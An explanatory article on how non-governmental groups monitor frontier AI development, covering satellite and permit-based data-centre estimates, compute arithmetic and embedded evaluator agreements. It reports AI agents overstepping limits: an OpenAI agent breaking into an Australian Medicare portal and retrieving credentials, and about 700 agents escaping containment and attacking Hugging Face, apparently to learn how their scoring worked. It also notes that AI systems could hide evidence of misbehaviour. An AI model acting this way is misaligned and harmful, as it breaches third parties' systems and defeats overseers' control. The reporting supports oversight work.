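# Non-governmental intelligence and monitoring organisations for advanced AI development

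## What there is to watch, and who can see it now

Non-state monitors are organisations outside government that gather and assess information about how companies and governments build and use the most capable AI systems. They include charities, university centres, companies and associations. They mainly watch frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable general-purpose models.

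A frontier developer needs a lot of processing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. It trains a model by running those chips for weeks or months, then tests the model, often uses it inside the company, and decides whether to release it. Outsiders can see the data centres and released products fairly well, but have a poor view of the steps in between. Mulgan and Siddarth, two policy researchers who want a global observatory for AI, point out that much about the field stays opaque, "often deliberately".

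### Intelligence, monitoring, verification and evaluation

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for what a private body can hope to do.

Intelligence is information that someone collects and assesses to warn a decision-maker, often about things that others wish to hide. For example, an analyst might infer from power contracts and chip shipments that a company is preparing a very large, unannounced training run, and tell a minister. *Responding to OSINT*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual scholarly definition of intelligence as information that helps an actor make better decisions than its competitors. A charity has no competitors in that sense, so a definition based on warning suits it better.

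Monitoring is regular observation of known developers, sites or systems. A group that photographs the same data centre every month and records how much it has grown is monitoring it.

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to a stated rule. If a treaty capped the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, verification would mean finding out whether a country's runs stayed under the cap. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) set a demanding standard in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by assuming that the inspected party is actively trying to hide a forbidden data centre or training run. No treaty of that kind exists yet, so verification in the strict sense can only check compliance with domestic laws and companies' own promises.

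Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance by setting it hacking tasks and scoring the results. Anyone can evaluate a model that is for sale. To evaluate an unreleased model, they need the developer's permission or a law that compels the developer to give them access.

### The ways of finding out

Wasil and colleagues sort ten monitoring methods by how much cooperation each requires. Five need none from the country under suspicion, three need its consent to inspections, and two need prior agreement on how manufacturers design advanced chips. They had states in mind as the users, and an organisation without state powers has fewer options.

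| Collection channel | What it can reveal about AI | Open to a private body? |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources: papers, permits, job advertisements, company filings | Who is building, where, and with which suppliers | Yes |
| Commercial satellite imagery | Sites, cooling equipment, progress of construction | Yes, while the vendor will sell |
| Human sources | Internal projects, hidden sites, broken promises | Yes, but without legal power to protect or reward them |
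| Power, customs and financial records | Size of a site, movement of chips, large purchases | Only what someone publishes or sells |
| Consented access | Models, staff, code, records of training and use | By invitation or contract |
| Chips that report their location or use | Where chips are, and some forbidden uses | Not without agreements that bind chip makers |
| Interception of communications, entry into computers | Plans and results that nobody meant to share | No: generally a crime without state authority |

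Open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from lawfully available material, has become much richer. A CSIS article describes how corporate filings and bills of lading (shipping documents that list a cargo) reveal supplier networks, subsidiaries and owners without the expense of clandestine access. Its main examples come from war, though: Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border and merchant ships broadcasting their position in the Red Sea. Chip shipments are only somewhat like these large objects moving in the open, and training runs are hardly like them at all.

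Companies that sell satellite images can delay or withhold them, so a private monitor that buys them can lose access, probably when tension is greatest. One week into the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, began delaying the release of high-resolution images of the region by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended it to all of Iran. Then the US government asked it to withhold images of designated areas, and the company began releasing images case by case.

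Insiders can report things that no camera picks up, and governments have tools for encouraging them that charities lack. Wasil and colleagues cite the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that follow from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customer funds, and three people who had reported the misuse later received $83 million between them. A private body can receive a tip, check it, publish it and help pay for a lawyer, but it cannot make retaliation illegal. Even with rewards, a determined organisation may cut its employees off from outside contact. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with staff, but someone would again have to let the interviewers in.

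A monitor could learn a good deal from records of electricity, trade and payments. It could estimate how much computing a data centre does from the total energy the site receives, but only coarsely, so this method may miss all but large violations. A surge of chip imports into a region, well beyond what its declared sites need, would be another sign. But Wasil and colleagues describe getting this information through espionage on the grid, measuring devices, customs data held by governments, and reports that banks file with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. A private monitor gets only the part that is sold or made public.

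Access with the developer's consent provides the most detailed information. Inspectors at a developer could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. A state can require such access by law, but a private assessor needs the developer's agreement, on terms the developer helps write.

### What a monitor would need to detect

The build-up of compute is the easiest thing to detect from outside. The first to know of it are the developer, the chip maker, the builders, the power company and the local office that grants permits. With so many parties involved, word tends to get out before the site opens. Wasil and colleagues think that methods needing no access can plausibly find large AI infrastructure. They also list ways to defeat these methods: putting the data centre underground or inside a power plant, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or spreading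 the chips over many smaller sites.

Large training runs are harder to observe. The developer's staff know when a run starts and how big it is, and if the developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company may know too. Outsiders usually learn of the run when the model comes out, if then. From the road or from orbit, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. According to Wasil and colleagues, even inspectors inside the building probably couldn't tell an unauthorised run from a permitted one unless the chips kept activity logs.

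The researchers who test an unreleased model are the first to learn what it can do, followed by any outside assessors or government institutes the developer has given access. Everyone else waits for the release and then relies heavily on what the developer reports.

A developer's internal use of its models is even less visible, and normally only its staff know about it. The developer can use a model to write code or run experiments for months before the public hears of it, and may never release it.

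Incidents differ from the other things to watch because they often have a victim, who may find out before the developer does. If the victim does not notice, only the developer has the records, and it may also learn of the event late.

When a company or a state carries out research in secret, the people doing it know about it, and sometimes a foreign intelligence agency does too. A secret project that needs a lot of compute has to house and power its chips, which gives outsiders a chance to detect it. A project that needs little compute leaves very little evidence beyond what the people involved remember, and Wasil and colleagues note that a project can guard against whistleblowers by staying small.

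### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 involved two of these, internal use and an incident. In June OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, taking many steps on its own, including on the live internet. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria.

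Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read internal files and settings and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records, and Australian ministers say the portal holds only aggregated data.

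OpenAI discovered the intrusion only later, in a review of earlier activity that it began after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the matter did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia.

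At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The public heard on 24 September, Australian time, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York, where it was still 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) records his complaint that the company took until 10 September to give "any notification at all".

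OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to write to the agency. Australians learned of it 14 days later, after 97 days in total. The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation is less convincing because the reported facts later changed. OpenAI's email of 10 September said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's account of the apology, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The apology also covered activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies.

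A non-state monitor working from open sources could not have found any of this. The evidence was in OpenAI's records of its own runs and, presumably, in the logs of a government server. The agency that owned the server also missed the breach, and Albanese promised that the investigation would look into why. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, dates the breach to 18 June in its entry under *government of australia*, but the entry relies on statements by Australian officials, who said nothing in public until September. An outside assessor with access to OpenAI's run records would have had a chance of finding the breach earlier, though perhaps a small one, since the company's own security team was searching through what it described as billions of runs.

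OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and it says its present monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it immediately. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was questioned. According to Antena 3, Kwon conceded there that the company should have told those affected much sooner. The claim about monitoring may well be right, but it comes from the company itself, and one known case is little evidence of how many others remain undiscovered.

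### Who should do the watching

Supporters of outside monitoring want independent groups to work from permits, imagery and other open sources, which they can use without the developers' consent. Others would place assessors inside the companies, with continuing access to staff and systems, because the models and records are there. Mulgan and Siddarth propose a standing Global AI Observatory, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel, to keep a worldwide database of incidents and a registry of the most important systems. Some would leave monitoring to states, which can compel answers, intercept information that nobody will volunteer, and act on what they learn.

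## The case for outside monitoring from open sources

Supporters of outside monitoring point out that a very large data centre is hard to build unnoticed. Private researchers can track one without the developer's agreement, so the developer cannot limit the scope of their work, delay publication or end their access after an awkward finding. Anyone who doubts a result can check the same images and permits. Tracking construction also gives early notice of new capacity. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected the sites it tracked to take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power.

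Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes a free database of large AI data centres. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, explained its purpose in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*: "Insiders have access to a lot of proprietary data, but many people do not."

### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

The first step is to find the site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and a lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images of the county and spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Searching for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus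 data centre in Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

From above, a data centre looks a lot like a warehouse. The researchers tell them apart by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. If they can't confirm the location from the images, they use AI tools to search local permit databases for an address. Air quality permits are especially useful because diesel generators pollute, so the builder has to declare how many it will install and how powerful they are.

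Next they date the construction. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they are frequent enough to show when the builder clears land and puts on roofs. For finer detail Epoch buys commercial images or orders new ones. It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. To tell which buildings were running, the researchers looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colours a moment apart, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026 they also saw water vapour above the towers of Building 1, which they took as a sign that it was running. Building 4 had no vapour and still had a crane over it. They counted it as operational only in May, when its fans were turning and cars had appeared outside.

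Then comes the power estimate. Almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. The researchers count the units and calculate:

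IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others gives an estimate of the whole facility's power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Using the model, they estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

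Most estimates are rougher than that. According to the product specifications, true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. It had tuned the model partly on those same comparisons, so the range probably overstates the model's accuracy. More generally, Epoch AI claims that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that would leave about a one in five chance that the true figure is below 71 MW or above 140 MW.

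Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. The researchers first took the condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Other documents help catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

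Epoch's forecasts offer another test. At launch, it expected Colossus 2, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. The later timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in June. Applying the 1.4 multiplier gives about 690 and 1,320 MW for the whole facility, so the site passed 1 GW roughly two to four months late. Epoch also forecast that the site would reach the computing capacity of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. By late November, Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million. These are good results for forecasts based on permits, pictures and company statements.

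Coverage has grown quickly but remains uncertain. Epoch AI's hub opened with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. In September 2026, *AI data centers* put its coverage at 86 sites and 44 per cent. In early December Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79, so the hub could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Many of the gaps are outside the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart that reuses Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86, and attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can confirm, not to where companies are building.

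### What satellite images show and miss

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group that has long studied nuclear sites from satellite images, examined the method in two case studies. For *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and identified the equipment at the original Colossus data centre in Memphis. The analyst had also worked on Epoch's hub, and the study uses the hub's method of estimating power. It is therefore better evidence of what analysts can see in the images than of whether Epoch's power figures are right.

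The analyst compared images of the Ajman site from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by its builder, Khazna. The company planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. In October 2024 it said it had broken ground, and images from that month were consistent with this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said that an initial phase would finish in December 2026.

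At Colossus, the images helped show whether the owner was complying with its permits. According to the study, xAI, as the company was then called, had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra machines. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Outsiders could verify compliance without asking anyone's permission because the permits limited the number of turbines, which stand outdoors. A limit on training would be much harder to check this way.

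The analyst could not see chips, server racks or indoor chillers, or tell how fast the fans were turning. Clouds sometimes hide a site. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, and vendors can withhold images. Once a data centre is finished, little changes outside, so images reveal more about construction than about operation. The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that an analyst could reliably find even a very large data centre without a lead on its location, because many look too ordinary.

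Smaller sites are harder still to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, examines how the outward signs weaken as sites get smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and the paper's threshold of 10,000 comes from a single analysis, a limitation noted in the paper.

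Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses production records to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch concentrates on sites that will reach about 100 MW, so its public list starts well above the smallest size at which images are useful.

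### From megawatts to a training run

A power estimate tells a policymaker little until someone converts it into the size of model that the site could train. The conversion takes two formulas:

Chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

Operations = chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Colossus 2 is a good example because several of the inputs are public. Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 MW from mid-June 2026, and still used that figure in September. SpaceX's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, lists three batches of Nvidia processors at the site: 110,000 with 210 MW of power, another 110,000 with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. That makes about 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or 1.89 kW for each chip and its share of the server. Epoch's method adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, for a total of 2.15 kW per chip. Dividing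 946 MW by 2.15 kW gives 440,000 chips.

Epoch's figure of 946 MW agrees with the filing because it is the filing's 830 MW plus 14 per cent. The images served as a check, and showed enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, which would mean some 395,000 chips. Cleanview, a data vendor, estimates roughly 550,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates the site's combined peak rate at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that it believes most frontier training runs use. That is 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. Suppose that a run achieves 40 per cent of it and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody outside the companies knows the true ones for Colossus 2. The result is:

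440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

The next table shows how the uncertainty grows. It uses Epoch's general factor of 1.4 for power, as one would for a site without such an informative filing. The range for power per chip comes from the three batches, and the ranges for utilisation, length of run and share of the site are assumptions.

| Step | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
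|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 2.0 |
| Chips, at 2.28, 2.15 or 2.07 kW each | 296,000 | 440,000 | 639,000 | 2.2 |
| Operations per second, at 30, 40 or 50% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3.6 |
| Operations in 60, 100 or 150 days | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 9 |
| The same, if the run gets a third, all or all of the site | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 27 |

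The last row matters because Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and the split between them is not public. A run in 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all the operation counts. But the table assumes that all the errors go in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, the overall spread is closer to fivefold than to 27-fold.

That is good enough for some questions but not others. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Colossus 2 could clearly exceed the strictest limit, but the loosest falls inside the range in the table, so an outsider could not be sure that one user's run would break it. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the site's IT power to 1,246 MW.

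### Capacity and use

Critics of this kind of monitoring object that a data centre shows only what someone could train, since it looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. AI infrastructure researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images do little to track the spread of computing power, because one can hardly tell from them the number, type or power use of a site's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

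The images often don't reveal whose work a site is doing. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 221 MW of IT power, but can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Thermal images may help a little, but they only show that the machines are running. A data centre in constant use stays at a nearly steady temperature through the day, and a thermal satellite that the company SatVu launched in March 2026 can pick out details as small as 3.5 metres.

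Supporters can accept all this and still argue for watching buildings, because a site's capacity limits what can be trained there. A site with 10,000 chips cannot complete a run that needs a million of them for three months, regardless of what its owner discloses. A government that learns of a site while its foundations are being laid also has a year or more to write rules, hire staff or ask the developer about its plans. Inspectors with a right of entry also need to know which sites to visit, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes open sources and satellite images as a way to identify suspect sites before an inspection.

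The ceiling will probably become less useful, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually fit in a site too small to notice. They are also getting better at spreading a training run over distant sites, so that the size of any one building doesn't limit it. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that both trends will lower the size at which a site matters, towards sizes where detection fails.

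So the objection is decisive against the idea that outsiders could verify a limit on training from images alone, but much weaker against the claim that they can warn of a build-up of compute and catch false statements about it.

### Projects and papers

A monitor can use papers, job advertisements, company filings and shared code to learn what people say they are trying to build, which overhead images of a building cannot show.

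The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, tried to list every project in the world aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Its first survey, in 2017, found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

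Most of that apparent growth came from better searching. For the first survey, the institute used the field's specialist journal, conference papers, web and scholarly searches, and its staff's own knowledge. In 2020 it added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. With this wider search, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 70 projects had been active in 2017. The first survey had therefore missed at least 25 of them, more than a third. Those projects did not need to be secret to be missed. The number of active projects appears to have risen only from 70 in 2017 to 72 in 2020.

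The second survey also had gaps. The researchers searched mainly in English and used only published information, so they called their total a lower bound. They found just five projects based in China, plus six that operated in both China and the United States. They also excluded many organisations that claimed to be working on AGI but showed little sign of it.

Measured mainly by staff, the four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss efforts to simulate the brain. Headcount did not show which of the four had the computing power to train frontier models, but a survey of data centres might have.

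Fitzgerald and colleagues also took their failure to find a large government project as a sign that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. They may have been right, but their method could not really support this conclusion, because a government with a secret project would have kept it out of the journals and websites they searched.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) covers some of what English-language searches miss. Its analysts read Chinese papers, policy documents and procurement notices, publish English translations, and study large collections of papers to see which institutes work on a subject and with whom. This can reveal a change in research direction well before a product appears. But laboratories choose what to publish, and an institute that stops publishing on a subject may have abandoned the work or made it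 secret.

Written sources and images are more useful together. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI found a local government announcement that Building 2 had passed a completion check around 23 September 2026. An image from August had shown little construction work left. The researchers allowed three more months for installing the servers and estimated that the building would start operating in late December.

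### Helping to enforce the EU AI Act

One proposal would use open-source intelligence to help enforce the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and places extra safety duties on its provider. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. A provider might miss the deadline, dispute the count or say nothing, and the Commission would then need another way to find out whether the model had passed the threshold.

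Images of data centres would not help much here. At the central estimate above, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over three hours. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that is easy to spot in satellite images, would take 15 days at the same utilisation. Practically every site on Epoch's list could train a model above the limit, so having such a site is almost no evidence that a company has trained one.

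Published details of the model are more useful. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit. Outsiders can often do this calculation for a model released for download with a technical report. For the largest companies' closed models, at least one of the two numbers is usually missing, and outsiders have to guess from the model's performance, price and speed.

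The Act provides a way to use such estimates. An independent scientific panel that suspects a model meets the conditions for the extra duties can formally alert the Commission. A charity could give the panel its calculation and sources. If the panel found them convincing, it could alert the Commission, which could then demand the training records from the provider.

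## The case for assessors inside the companies

Most of the evidence about how a company trains, tests and uses its models is in its own files. People who want assessors inside the companies conclude that a monitor should accept some limits on what it examines and publishes, in exchange for access to those files.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An assessor can read the material and publish a reasoned conclusion instead. The public then has to trust the assessor, which is easier than trusting the company only if the assessor is free to disagree with the company.

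Before 2026, developers mostly brought in outsiders to test models and look for gaps in their safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. They point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

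Testing just before release can also come too late. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. OpenAI never planned to release the model in the Medicare case, so a check tied to release would have missed it.

Longer visits have already revealed problems that nobody could find from outside. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also found new vulnerabilities. These monitoring systems are meant to catch misbehaviour during internal use.

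In METR's earlier work, access already came with limits on what it could publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers then approved which non-public facts could go into the public one. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, it read an unredacted internal review and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's assessment depended, but it could not publish the answers at the time.

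### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known test of inside access came after an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment meant to contain them. Some of the agents escaped to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the agents' records, but according to its technical report on the incident, published in August, it did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

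OpenAI asked two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to investigate. At first they had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

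Hugging Face could study the intrusion in its own systems, but it could hardly have reconstructed what 1,200 agents had written to one another inside OpenAI. The finding about the agents' motive also matters for safety, because a company that thinks they were after the answers might just hide the answers better. But agents that will break into another company to learn how they are being scored could do so in many other tests.

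The investigators had far more material than they could read. Three people reading without pause for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. The investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt added in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that he lacked good methods for understanding what many agents working together are doing and trying to achieve.

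So the counts and the broad course of events are probably more reliable than the account of motive, because establishing motive depends on reading and interpreting a large body of text. Even a complete reading would depend on the records being accurate. In October METR warned that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

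The case provides less evidence about whether an assessor would discover an incident that a company had missed or kept quiet. The investigators came in to study one known event after the victim had gone public. When their report appeared, OpenAI had already documented the Medicare intrusion but had not yet told the Australian government about it.

### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him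 as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Ten days later OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with President Donald Trump. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also does not settle how much assessors should see, whom they should report to, or who should fund them, so a company could comply by commissioning a narrow review of its own choosing.

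The details were harder to negotiate. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and should disclose limits on access and redactions. The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to the agency's report, which NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

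OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse training runs. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

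OpenAI said the programme's assessments "support our commitments" under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter thezvi that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He thought the agreements plausibly satisfied the accord but fell well short of the pledge. Transluce agrees with the second point as it applies to its own work, and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

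### The terms compared

Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce are the easiest to compare, because the parties have described the terms in some detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months | Several staff for six weeks from early December |
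| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | In the first stage, selected models and saved versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
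| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Power to block or redact | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models |
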